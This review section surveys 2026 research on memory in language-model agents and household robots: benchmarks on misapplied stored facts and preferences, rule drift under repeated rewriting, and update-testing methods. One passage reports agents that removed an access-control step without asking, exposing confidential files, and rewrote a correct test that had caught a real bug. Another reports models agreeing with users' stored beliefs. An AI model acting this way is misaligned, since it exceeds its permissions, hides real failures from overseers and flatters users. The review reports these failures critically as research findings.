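*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested 18 language models on 500 cases, each with 4 to 16 stored statements about a user followed by a question. In 200 cases, the statements included facts from an unrelated part of the user's life, and a model failed if these facts inappropriately influenced its answer. Another 200 tested whether stored beliefs made the model agree with the user when it should have been objective. In the last 100, a good answer required the stored facts. Another language model graded the answers.

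The median failure rate was 53% for unrelated facts, 97.8% for stored beliefs and 16.5% for the cases that needed memory. On unrelated facts, failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3.

These rates overstate how often the problem would occur in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail. In the two harmful categories, they also counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was bad. A model with a 53% failure rate would give a bad answer between about 22% and 53% of the time, depending on how much its bad answers fall in the same cases.

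The stored facts did cause the failures, though. When the researchers randomly swapped the lists between cases, failures from unrelated facts became 2 to 12 times rarer. Models went wrong when a fact seemed to fit the question, for example because the two shared a phrase. They also applied the user's traits to other people in similar situations. A kitchen robot that did this might serve a vegetarian's guests only vegetarian food.

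Some models mostly avoided these mistakes without neglecting useful memories. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of the cases with unrelated facts and only 2% of those that needed memory. Gemini 3 Flash was almost as good at using memory, failing 4% of those cases, but it failed 79.5% of the cases with unrelated facts. GPT-4o had the opposite problem, failing 13% of the cases with unrelated facts and 53% of those that needed memory.

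*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how models apply users' style preferences when writing formal messages. For example, a user who likes jokes and emojis might ask for help with a loan application. All 10 models could recall every preference, but they applied unsuitable ones between 38% and 86% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the most selective, applying 87% of the suitable preferences and 41% of the unsuitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro barely distinguished between them, applying 89% of the suitable ones and 86% of the unsuitable ones.

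The design of *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is the easiest to adapt for robots. Each of its 1,227 pairs combines one preference and one request with two situations, and the preference should apply in only one of them. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user has plenty of credit in the first situation but only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn in the second.

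Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, got both situations right in 24% to 66% of pairs when they chose from four replies, but in 4% to 18% when they wrote their own. In their written answers, they followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. These percentages leave out answers that hedged between two options. A model that can recognize a suitable reply may still not write one, much as the planners in MEMENTO could identify the right memory but then fail to use it.

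Some of these failures are debatable. Claude Opus 5 told the user who had little credit to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The benchmark counts that as wrong, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree with the advice. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs and agreed 99% of the time, but they judged when the preference should apply, not whether the models' answers were acceptable.

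*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,050 conversations that each end in a question the model could answer without the conversation, so memory can lower scores much more than it can raise them. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.2% without memory and 71.2% with the best of five memory methods, and a smaller Qwen3 model fell from 81.8% to 71.0%. In one case, a user had required a strict template for production work and later asked for a quick local check, with the answer as a plain number. The model returned the whole template, applying the rule to a task outside production work.

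Other cases involve harsh corrections. For example, a model recommends epinephrine for a child with a severe allergic reaction, and the user insults the model and says the drug would kill this child, who has a rare disorder. The model then refuses to recommend epinephrine for a different, healthy child. In cases like this, Gemini scored 66.4% for correctness, compared with 91.1% when the user made the same point calmly.

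Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the abuse. In their printed example, however, the calm user also says that the drug is unsafe "for him specifically", and the assistant repeats that this applies to "this patient". Stating the scope may have helped as much as the polite tone. An angry user is unlikely to state it, so a robot may have to ask.

### From chat assistants to robots

Chat benchmarks measure what a model writes. Software agents are closer to robots because they act on their notes, changing files and operating websites.

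*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that applied notes from harmless requests too broadly. In one example, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had a note from a request to delete a scratch file. It later removed an access-control step without asking, which opened confidential case files to every reader on the account. It did something unsafe in all 10 runs with the note. In another example, an agent had a note from ten repairs of outdated software tests, which said to fix the test rather than the code. It then rewrote a correct test that had caught a real bug, whereas without the note it kept the test and reported the bug. These individual cases don't show how often agents make such mistakes, but a household robot could easily make a similar one by treating permission to throw out one old newspaper as permission to clear the desk.

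In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave browser agents plausible advice that was wrong for the task. (Their test set shares the name MemTrapBench with a different benchmark.) On 77 web tasks chosen because memory affected the outcome, five models followed the bad advice at the first step 63% to 72% of the time. In the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B followed it, success fell from 49.0% to 23.5%. Success rates fell more for stronger models, because they would have succeeded more often without the advice.

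The underlying weakness probably carries over to robots, since planners like CarryOn's also have to decide which stored preferences matter. The percentages don't carry over, because the researchers chose difficult cases, and the findings about stored beliefs have little bearing on tasks like loading a dishwasher. The chat benchmarks also describe the situation in words, while a robot has to notice for itself, for example, that the person at the table is a guest.

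### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to use stored preferences only where they fit. This instruction cut Gemini 3 Pro's use of unsuitable preferences from 86% to 13% in Yoon and colleagues' test on formal messages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 53% to 14%, while their use of suitable ones fell by less than 4 percentage points. It helped less in Lu and colleagues' test, where GPT-6 Astra still followed the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs, down from 71%. The limit on someone's coffee credit is easier to overlook than the formality of a loan application, and a robot's situations will often be more like the coffee credit.

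A stricter search is a poor substitute. Pulipaka and colleagues tried showing models only the memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut failures caused by unrelated facts from 50% to 0%, but raised failures to use needed facts from 20% to 97%. Similarity scores also don't show when a rule is missing a condition. The curtain rule matches "Do the curtains" equally well on Saturday and Tuesday. When Lu and colleagues gave a classifier only the preference and the request, it applied the preference in both situations for 99.4% of pairs.

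*COUNTERMEM* (2026) stores each of a software agent's corrections with a field that describes when it applies. The tests include look-alike tasks, where a familiar correction would be wrong, and a version of the memory without the field. The results favor keeping the field. In familiar environments, the memory supplied guidance less often than a competing one (76.9% against 82.4% of the time), but the agent succeeded more often with it.

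The robot can't store a condition that the user never mentioned, and few people giving a correction on a Tuesday would think to add "but not at weekends". It can at least store the user's reason, if they gave one, along with the day and who was present. A later reader can learn more about the rule's scope from the reason "the handle is wood" than from the instruction "wash it by hand".

The best evidence for keeping the original examples comes from Zhang and colleagues' simulated robots. Their system, the scope ladder, follows the user's past judgment of an action if the situation is nearly identical. Otherwise it combines predictions from past judgments, about 1,800 possible rules and a simple statistical model, giving more weight to those that have been more accurate so far. The robot gains a point for an acceptable action, loses a point for a wrong one and gets nothing for holding back.

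| Average score per job, 150 simulated sites | Every situation new | About 62% repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Past judgments only | 0.492 | 0.653 |
| Rules and statistical model only | 0.551 | 0.621 |
| Scope ladder | 0.573 | 0.699 |

Rules did better in new situations and past judgments did better in repeated ones, so a robot that discards either will do worse in one of them. The system used rules from a hand-written grammar, and software generated the users' requirements and feedback. In a smaller test, an 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the rules and did much worse in new situations, mostly because its rules were too narrow.

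The planner itself may not need to read the originals. *After the Fix* (2026) gave software agents either the full record of a corrected task or a short skill distilled from it. In one setting, the agents completed 67 of 100 later tasks with the full record, 64 with the skill, and 42 with neither. In another, the figures were 41, 42, and 44, so neither the record nor the skill helped.

The original examples are more useful when the software has to write a better rule. If the user moves the black socks to the drawer and the four earlier garments are still saved, a language model can look for a rule that fits all five. If only the color rule was saved, the model can add an exception for black socks, but it can't detect that the color rule was wrong from the start.

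Checking a rule against its own examples would catch the copying errors that TidyBot's model made, but the color rule and the sock rule would both pass because both fit the examples. A more useful check is to have the language model write a second rule that also fits, then name an object that the two rules would treat differently. The robot can ask the user about that object or wait until it turns up. APRICOT works roughly this way, and it outperformed plain summaries, which is good evidence for the approach, at least with a simulated user.

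Developers can also build such tests in advance by copying the pairs Lu and colleagues used, which keep the same rule and request but change the situation so that the rule applies in one and not in the other. Bärmann and colleagues did this on a small scale when they checked that ARMAR-6 didn't bring the ladder for a kitchen counter. A test needs both situations because a robot that ignored all its rules would pass if it were tested only where the rule doesn't apply.

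### How broad a rule should be

Robots should store some broad rules as well as narrow ones. A user who otherwise has to correct the robot about the bread knife, the spatula, the salad servers and the rolling pin, one at a time, would be better off with a broad rule that is occasionally wrong.

The best breadth depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the user would want the rule applied to a new object, *a* the cost of applying it wrongly, and *b* the cost of wrongly leaving it out. Applying the rule has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, which means when

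p > a / (a + b)

Washing a bowl by hand unnecessarily takes a minute or two, while wrongly putting it in the dishwasher might crack it. If the second mistake is 20 times as bad as the first, the robot should wash the bowl by hand whenever there is more than about a 5% chance that the rule covers it. With a rule about throwing things away, applying the rule wrongly is the worse mistake. If wrongly discarding something is 20 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the robot should be about 95% sure that the rule covers an item before discarding it. A rule that protects things can therefore be broad, but one that permits something irreversible should stay narrow.

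When the robot is unsure, it can ask, but asking has drawbacks too. Zhang and colleagues subtract half a point for each question, and their robot asks when its confidence in the best action is between 25% and 75%. At 75%, acting without asking earns an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points, the same as asking and then acting correctly. The right penalty is harder to set for real users. *EgoAsk* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which a robot's questions improved its learning but did not significantly reduce the time people spent teaching it.

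In a small simulated trial, Zhang and colleagues compared the scope ladder with an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol that had stored examples and could edit its own rules. Out of 120 scored jobs each, the scope ladder completed 96 acceptably and the GPT agent completed 94. The GPT agent asked 11 optional questions and chose 9 wrong actions, while the scope ladder asked 6 and chose 13. Most people would rather answer five extra questions if a wrong action means a broken glass, but they might prefer fewer questions if it means a cup in a slightly odd place.

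## What repeated rewriting does to stored rules

A rule that was correct when the robot stored it can become wrong even if nobody in the household changes a habit. Many systems keep their stored entries short by consolidation, in which a language model periodically reads the current entries along with whatever has happened since and writes a new version. The model often doesn't see the user's original words again, so if one version drops a condition, the model has no reason to restore it in the next. Gradual change of this kind, which no user asked for, is called drift.

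Suppose the robot stored a good rule after Monday's correction, and a language model tidies the rule store every weekend. In this invented example, the rule loses its condition in three rewrites:

| Version | Stored rule | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Wash utensils by hand if the handle is wood | |
| First rewrite | Wash wooden-handled knives and spatulas by hand | Named the objects that came up that week |
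| Second rewrite | Wash knives and spatulas by hand | Merged the rule with a note about a steel chef's knife |
| Third rewrite | Wash utensils by hand | Shortened a list |

The robot now washes a steel ladle by hand, even though each edit to the rule looks like reasonable tidying. If nobody objects, that week's log seems to support the new rule, and the early mistake becomes evidence for the next version.

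If each rewrite keeps a rule's condition with probability *p*, and a lost condition never returns, the condition survives *n* rewrites with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per rewrite, it has a 36% chance of surviving 20 rewrites. A robot that consolidates its rules every night would do that many in about three weeks.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated summaries can also strengthen a user's preference, so that "less salt, please" might end up as "never uses salt". Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, measured two other kinds of drift in facts that language models had stored about people. With the model Gemma, errors about when something happened rose from 8.4% when the facts were first extracted to 69.7% by the fourth round of rewriting. Errors about whether something was planned, uncertain or done rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. In a household, this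 kind of error could turn "thinking of going vegetarian" into "vegetarian". The mix of records also changed between rounds, so Liu and Zhao don't attribute the whole rise in either kind of error to rewriting.

### The same experience, summarized once or many times

The most direct evidence on drift comes from software agents, not robots. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested agents on simulated households described in text, online shopping, science experiments, everyday apps and puzzles. They gave a language model the same past episodes in different ways:

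- One pass: the model read all the episodes together and wrote its lessons once.
- Grouped: the model summarized each type of task separately, and software joined the results.
- Streaming: the model received the episodes in small batches and updated its lessons after each one, as a robot in daily use would have to.

In a control condition, agents received the record of each episode, with no lessons drawn across episodes. The agents had everything in their prompts, so a failed search couldn't explain a poor result.

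In the text-based household ALFWorld, an agent types commands to find objects, heat, cool or clean them, and put them away. Streaming the episodes scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower than processing the same episodes in one pass. Grouping the tasks scored higher than a single pass over mixed tasks.

The puzzles gave the most striking result. Each one shows pairs of colored grids, and the agent has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, had solved without any memory. They then had it write lessons from those same puzzles, with the correct solutions in front of it. By the tenth round of streaming updates, it could solve only 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. With one-pass lessons, it stayed at or close to 100%. (In the abstract, they write that the model failed on 54% of the puzzles, but in the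 body and the figure, its accuracy was about 54%.)

The contrast was smaller across ten repetitions, in which the model averaged 70.0% on the 19 puzzles with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streaming. Puzzles chosen because a model has solved them will include some lucky successes, so its score could fall somewhat from 100% even without any memory. That selection doesn't explain the 14-point difference between the two schedules, because both used the same puzzles and solutions.

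Zhang and colleagues also repeated the streaming test on a wider set of 33 puzzles. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the set, and 38.5% after ten. They had chosen puzzles that were solvable without memory, which inflates the first figure but can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%. After the tenth pass, the model failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs.

The episode records did well as a control. In ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues compared them with three published methods for distilling experience into lessons, averaging over four repeats:

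| Tasks completed in ALFWorld | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52% | 51% |
| All episode records | 91% | 82% |
| ACE | 75% | 60% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69% | 46% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57% | 48% |

A language model had summarized each episode once, so these records were not completely raw. But because it never merged or rewrote the summaries, details from one episode couldn't get into the record of another.

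### How the lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues traced the damage to three causes, one of which was that the model grouped unlike cases together. The puzzles came from six families, which differ in the shapes the program has to change, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame. When the model had to consolidate after every batch, it often merged lessons from different families. For example, it added a matching step from a second family and a coloring step from a third to an entry about shapes inside a frame, and the resulting procedure solved puzzles from none of the three. The model could tell the families apart when it was allowed to keep examples, but it took 568 examples before it had kept some from all six.

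After one run had gone through the 19 puzzles ten times, its memory held a single lesson: find the frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out the shapes inside. The model was then given a new puzzle that only required erasing the shapes of one color. It followed the lesson, produced an empty grid, and failed all ten tests. Without memory, it passed all ten. A memory can be worse than none because the agent may apply a stored lesson instead of examining the new problem.

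The model also removed the conditions that limited when its lessons applied. In the science simulation, one entry recommended a lighter, a fire or an oven for changing the state of a substance, although many of those tasks require cooling. Zhang and colleagues compared lessons written from the current task alone with lessons consolidated over all the tasks so far. Over 15 tasks, the model's total score in the simulation was 203 points lower with the consolidated lessons. Overgeneralized entries also built up about five times as fast with consolidation, as judged by a language model.

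The third problem was overfitting. When the model kept seeing puzzles from only one family, its lessons continued to work on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Repetition could also remove the useful details from a lesson. GPT-5 mini spent 50 rounds rewriting a lesson about recoloring the largest object. The first version gave maximum size as an example of what to measure, but the last referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute".

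In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web article about the experiments, Zhang argues that rewriting is most likely to remove specific details, such as a color or a container, because language models produce likely text and those details are the least predictable part of a lesson. Over many rewrites, the memory comes to resemble what the model would write as a good lesson more than a record of what happened. This explanation fits the examples, but the experiments don't test it directly.

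Of these tests, the long run in the text household most closely resembles a robot's rule store. GPT-5.4 first wrote ten good lessons from 768 successful episodes. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, then rewrote the memory 200 times, adding six episodes each time. An agent completed 41 of 48 test tasks with the original lessons and 22 with the final version, only three more than with no memory.

After 20 rewrites, the memory still included the useful fact that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. After 200, that fact was gone, two entries were identical, and 21 of the 38 entries began with advice to light every target with the desk lamp, though only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. The lamp rule had lost the condition that limited it to one kind of task. The weak model probably made this worse, but a company might well use one to save money on routine memory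 maintenance.

### Which part of the update does the damage

Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do during each update. These results are for GPT-5.4 after 400 puzzles, with an update after each one. Without memory, it scored 38.6%.

| What each update allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding, deleting and rewriting lessons | 43.2% |
| Adding only, with earlier lessons visible | 50.0% |
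| Adding and deleting, but no rewriting | 64.0% |
| Adding only, with earlier lessons hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeping the solved puzzles, with no lessons | 76.6% |

The researchers call rewriting the most damaging step, and forbidding it raised accuracy by 20.8 points when the model could still delete lessons. But hiding the earlier lessons raised accuracy by nearly as much, 20 points, when the model could only add lessons. An old lesson can evidently do harm even if nobody edits it, by influencing how the model reads the next case. Hiding old lessons isn't practical, because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it can't see. It also didn't help when the model updated its lessons after every eight puzzles.

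In these tests, neither deleting whole entries nor leaving them alone did any harm. This suggests that a robot's software should add or remove individual rules rather than have a model reword the whole store. Updating less often also helped. When the model had to consolidate, it scored 59.0% if it updated after every 32 puzzles and 43.2% if it updated after each one.

Another possible remedy is to let the model decide when to consolidate. Given the choice, it mostly stored solved puzzles and wrote few lessons, and over 400 steps it generally solved more puzzles than when it had to consolidate every time. The advantage is less certain in the ten-run averages, where optional consolidation finished ahead only when updates came after every puzzle, and finished slightly or clearly behind with larger batches.

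Prompt length did not cause the decline, since padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. Automatically improving the agent's instructions raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, but under the winning instructions, the agent was to treat the stored strategy as a hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

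### Stronger models

Zhang and colleagues also gave four stronger models full control of their own memory inside a coding agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete entries, with as much reasoning as they could use.

| Accuracy on 50 puzzles | No memory | Best point | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
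| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores peaked and then declined. Three finished no better than they had started, while Claude Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain. Chance exaggerates the pattern a little, because the best of several scores is usually a lucky one and each puzzle is worth two points, but it is unlikely to explain falls of 10 to 22 points in all four models. Greater ability didn't prevent the decline within this group: GPT-5.5, the best at solving the puzzles, had the least to gain from memory and ended up 10 points worse off. Stronger models have come out since, and they may keep better notes.

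### When summaries help

Written rules can still help a robot. TidyBot placed more objects correctly when its model summarized the examples first, and MEMO's robot arm did better after clustering reduced the amount of advice it had. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, lessons often helped at first. On the shopping tasks, the score rose from 0.20 without memory to 0.64 when Agent Workflow Memory used lessons from 8 examples, then fell back to 0.20 with lessons from 128.

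One difference is how many times a model processes the same material. TidyBot's model writes its summary once. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to three lessons from each of a software agent's past runs, then left the lessons unchanged. The agent's average score over eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without memory and 87.0 with the lessons. Their full system, WikiTrace, also links each lesson to the original run and instructs the agent to check that run if the lesson is unclear, conflicts with another, or comes from a failure. This raised the score to 90.2.

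The links also reduced the harm from bad lessons. With WikiTrace, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it could normally do without memory, compared with 6.5% when it had the lessons alone. When the agent ran again without memory, it failed 9.7% of them, so even the unlinked lessons prevented more failures than they caused.

MEMO protects its advice in a different way, by giving its model templates of working code when the model condenses that advice. Streaming consolidation usually has only the previous version to compare a new one with.

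The remaining difference is whether the evidence is kept after the rewriting. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends storing complete raw records alongside any summaries. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is the safer default, but they point out that raw histories grow without limit and are hard to combine into something new. A household robot, for example, can't read five years of records before each task.

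A compromise is to keep the records and write a new rule whenever one is needed. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested this with software agents on text-based household tasks, shopping tasks and science tasks. Their system can write guidance from past episodes before each task, and discards it afterward. It averaged 59.9% success, compared with 53.5% for an agent that used only the episodes and 49.0% for one that stored its rules. When they changed their system to store the guidance, success fell by 3 to 28 points in all four settings they tried. The drawback for a household is that the user never sees a settled rule to approve or correct.

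Even raw records can cause an old mistake to recur. Wang and colleagues describe how a wrong rule shapes an agent's actions, which enter the record and lead a model that reads it later to infer the same rule again. Deleting the rule doesn't remove those actions from the record. If a robot has spent a month washing steel ladles by hand, a model could infer from its log that the household likes them washed that way. The record therefore has to separate what the user said or did from what the robot did on its own initiative, and a model should treat only the first as evidence of a preference.

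### Testing an update before accepting it

Software can also test a new version of the memory before the agent uses it. In *The Past Is Prologue*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a controller called Janus that adds this test to existing memory systems. After each task, the memory system proposes an update as usual, and Janus either accepts it or keeps the old memory.

Testing every update would be slow, so Janus looks for unusual ones. It converts the text of the old and new memories into embeddings and subtracts one from the other to get the direction of the change, *zₜ*. It also keeps a running average of past changes:

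mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 zₜ

Janus tests an update only if the cosine similarity between *zₜ* and the previous average, *mₜ₋₁*, is below zero, meaning the update opposes the recent trend. It accepts all other updates without testing them.

To test an update, Janus has the agent answer up to 25 earlier questions twice, once with the old memory and once with the updated one, and keeps the memory that scores higher. Twelve of the questions represent the range of tasks so far. Eight are questions whose answers went from right to wrong, or the reverse, after an earlier memory change. The other five are recent. In one case, the update would have lowered accuracy on the test questions from 58.3% to 25.0%, so Janus rejected it. In another, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 86.7%, and Janus accepted the update.

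Chen and colleagues added Janus to two memory systems, each running on two language models, and tested them on math, science and engineering questions, programming problems and requests to software tools. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 to 4.6 points in the four combinations and improved on every set of tasks. Accuracy was also steadier over time. Without Janus, accuracy with several of the memories peaked partway through and then fell.

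Janus's benefit depends heavily on its settings. On one set of science questions, accuracy was 73.4% without Janus and 81.5% with its standard settings. Accuracy fell to 76.9% when the number of stored test questions rose from 20 to 25, and to 72.8% with a slightly less sensitive trigger. More test questions should make the decision more reliable, so some of the 81.5% was probably luck. The trigger also misses a kind of drift that matters for household rules. A memory that loses one small condition at a time may keep moving in the same direction, and Janus would then accept every step without a test.

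Janus only works with questions that have known answers, such as exam questions, and kitchen tasks mostly lack them. A robot could use its saved corrections and example placements instead. Before accepting a rewritten rule, software could query the planner about what to do with the bread knife, the wooden spatula and the steel ladle, and compare the answers with what the user has said about each. The arm wouldn't have to move, and the test could run overnight. It would catch the rewrite that dropped the mention of wooden handles, but only if the user had told the robot that the ladle could go in the dishwasher.

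## Keeping rules current when the household changes

Even a rule that a language model has recorded correctly can go out of date, because people change jobs, fall ill and have visitors. Suppose a robot has the standing rule "Put the laptop in the backpack at eight." One Tuesday it does so, and the user says, "Leave the laptop on the bedroom desk." The user may have started a job that they do from home, which is a lasting change. They may have the day off, which is a temporary exception. Or they may have the flu, in which case the old rule will apply again next week and the new one the next time they are ill. The user's words are the same in all three cases, so the robot can't tell them apart unless it asks or notices something else, such as a cough.

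### Why the newest entry shouldn't always win

The simplest policy is to follow whatever the user said last. The table shows how many mistakes the robot makes under this policy and two others, assuming it handles the laptop once a day and the user corrects every mistake.

| Mistakes | Newest entry wins | Rule never changes | Robot knows the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job at home | 1 | 1 every day | 1 |
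| One day off | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three illnesses of ten days each | 6 | 30 | 1 |

Following the newest entry works well when the user starts a new job. When the user takes a day off, it is worse than ignoring them, because the robot also leaves the laptop on the desk the next morning. When the user is ill from time to time, the robot makes one mistake each time they fall ill and another each time they recover, and it never improves. The last column assumes the robot can tell when the user is ill, which is the hard part.

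CarryOn follows the newest entry and overwrites the old one. Its planner got 20 of 24 steps right after a change of diet, but it keeps no record of the old routine to use if that routine returns.

*FadeMem* (2026) describes a gentler version for software agents. When a language model judges that a new memory contradicts an old one, the software multiplies the old one's strength by

exp(−ρ · a)

Here ρ sets how strong the effect is, and *a* is the time between the two memories as a fraction of a fixed window, with a maximum of 1. For example, with invented values of 2 for ρ and 30 days for the window, a rule stored yesterday would keep 94% of its strength and a rule stored a month ago would keep 14%. Weakening the oldest rules most is right for a change of job, but one remark during a bout of flu would also nearly erase the rule for a habit of many years.

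*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six memory systems for software agents handle three kinds of conflict. The test used simulated conversations with 12 invented users, each with about 52 sessions. Some questions concerned true updates, where a later statement replaces an earlier one. Others concerned false contradictions, where the later statement is wrong and the earlier one still holds. The rest concerned preferences that apply under different conditions, such as coffee in the morning and herbal tea at night.

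| Correct answers | True updates | False contradictions | Conditional preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% |
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% |

LangMem was the best at updates and the worst at conditional preferences. *StaleBench* (2026) suggests this is because LangMem writes new values over old ones. While storing 329 statements, it added 327 entries and changed existing ones 375 times. The questions about conditional preferences named a preference and asked when it applied, so a system that kept the preference but lost its condition would get them wrong. LangMem's search found the memory it needed for 78% of the questions about updates but only 20% of those about conditions.

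The other systems don't show a simple trade-off. MemOS did fairly well at everything, while Mem0 was poor at updates and wasn't the best at conditions either. But a developer who tested only updates would have chosen LangMem, which would probably be a bad choice for a household where the right answer depends on who is ill or what day it is.

### A resident who falls ill twice

*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, by Oliver Wang and Mani Srivastava (2026), directly tests the case of a routine that returns. Its simulated households have two or three residents, eight or nine rooms and 76 to 104 objects. The residents follow their normal routine for 13 days. On days 14 to 23, one of them is ill and stays at home, so a glass, for example, is more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand than in the kitchen. The normal routine then resumes, and in the longer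 runs the same resident falls ill again on days 32 to 41.

The robot has to answer questions about where an object is. It looks in one room and, if the object isn't there, in up to two more. In each room it sees every object and recognizes the residents, but nobody tells it that anyone is ill. Wang and Srivastava compared five kinds of memory, four of which use the language model Qwen3.8-27B:

- Last-seen uses no language model. It lists every room where the robot has seen the object, newest first, and the robot searches them in that order.
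- The claim store contains notes that the model revises every night, each with a condition for when it holds. The model can't look up past sightings.
- The ACE-style playbook has the same restriction, but the model also reflects on the day and merges notes, as in the published method ACE.
- With "history only", the model reads up to 40 recent sightings of the object and writes no notes.
- With "history and notes", the model reads the sightings and also writes notes.

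The main test asked 2,480 questions over 31 days in ten households.

| | History and notes | History only | Last-seen | Claim store | ACE-style playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right room first | 85.6% | 85.2% | 82.1% | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| Found within three rooms | 96.6% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 86.9% | 85.3% |

Last-seen beat both kinds of summary in every household. Part of its lead came from updating its list after every room, while the model revised its notes only at night. A version of last-seen that also updated only at night did as well as the claim store at choosing the first room.

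Hiding the notes lowered the claim store's first-room accuracy by 23.5 points, so they did contain useful information. But they made no measurable difference once the model could read the history. The top two methods differ by 0.4 points, while two runs that began with identical prompts could differ by about 2 points. Both methods' lead over last-seen is also unreliable. Letting the claim store's model read the history had a much larger effect, raising its accuracy from 75.8% to 84.1% in a rerun.

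The language model did help when an object wasn't in the first room searched. On the first day of the illness, the method using history and notes found 57% of the moved objects within three rooms, compared with 24% for last-seen, presumably because a model can guess where a sick person's things might be. On the first normal day after the illness, first-room accuracy for the moved objects was also down from over 80% before the illness, to 42.2% with last-seen, 49.6% with history only and 63.5% with history and notes. The notes may have helped that day, but the figures come from at most 80 questions.

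### The second illness

Three households ran for 50 days, long enough to include the second illness. Wang and Srivastava looked at the 14 objects that change rooms when the resident is ill and measured how far first-room accuracy fell on the first day of each illness, compared with the four days before. They then replayed three of the methods, deleting each sighting from the first illness as it arrived.

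| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | First illness | Second illness | Second illness, with the first deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-seen | 59 | 31 | 61 |
| History only | 47 | 25 | 33 |
| History and notes | 57 | 29 | 45 |
| Claim store | 51 | 48 | not tested |
| ACE-style playbook | 66 | 63 | not tested |

The methods that kept the history fell about half as far the second time, while those that kept summaries fell nearly as far as before. Deleting the first illness from the history removed all of the last-seen method's improvement and part of the improvement for the two methods that used a language model with the history.

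Last-seen improved because, after the resident recovers, its list has the laptop's usual room first and the bedroom, where the laptop was during the illness, second. When the resident falls ill again and the laptop isn't in its usual room, the robot looks in the bedroom next.

Some of the improvement in first-room accuracy came from learning during the day, since a successful search helps with later questions about the same object. The version of last-seen that updated only at night fell 41 points in the first illness and 47 in the second. The first question about each object on the first day of the illness is therefore a fairer measure of what the robot remembered. On these questions, last-seen found the object within three rooms 23% of the time in the first illness and 85% in the second. The claim store went from 52% to 53%, and the ACE-style playbook from 53% to 60%. There were only 13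 cases in the first illness and 11 in the second, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

Last-seen tries the newest room first, but the robot keeps the older entries and falls back on them if that fails. This works well in a search, where a wrong guess only means a trip to another room. But a planner making lunch can't serve ham and then try the previous diet if the user objects. It has to choose correctly the first time, so it needs to know when each entry applies.

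### What the notes left out

A week after the resident had recovered in the ten-household test, the three methods that write notes held 426 notes that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. The model had evidently noticed where things went. It had attached these conditions:

| Condition in the note | Number of notes |
|---|---|
| A time of day | 238 |
| "Always" | 133 |
| A person being at home | 12 |
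| Something else | 43 |
| Someone being ill | 0 |

Time of day is the wrong feature to use because it gives the robot no way to recognize the next illness. It is a natural guess for a model that has just seen a glass on a nightstand at three in the afternoon, and it fits that day's sightings. The notes about a person being at home didn't identify illness either, since they were also true on healthy days. One note placed the sick resident's glass in the bedroom during the illness, but a later revision removed the bedroom and changed the condition to "always".

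Wang and Srivastava also tested whether the model could use the cause if they supplied it. In eight runs, they told the model on the night before the illness that a resident was sick and staying at home. Each time, before seeing any of that person's things move, the model predicted where they would go. The next day, the object was in one of the predicted rooms for 47 of 59 questions.

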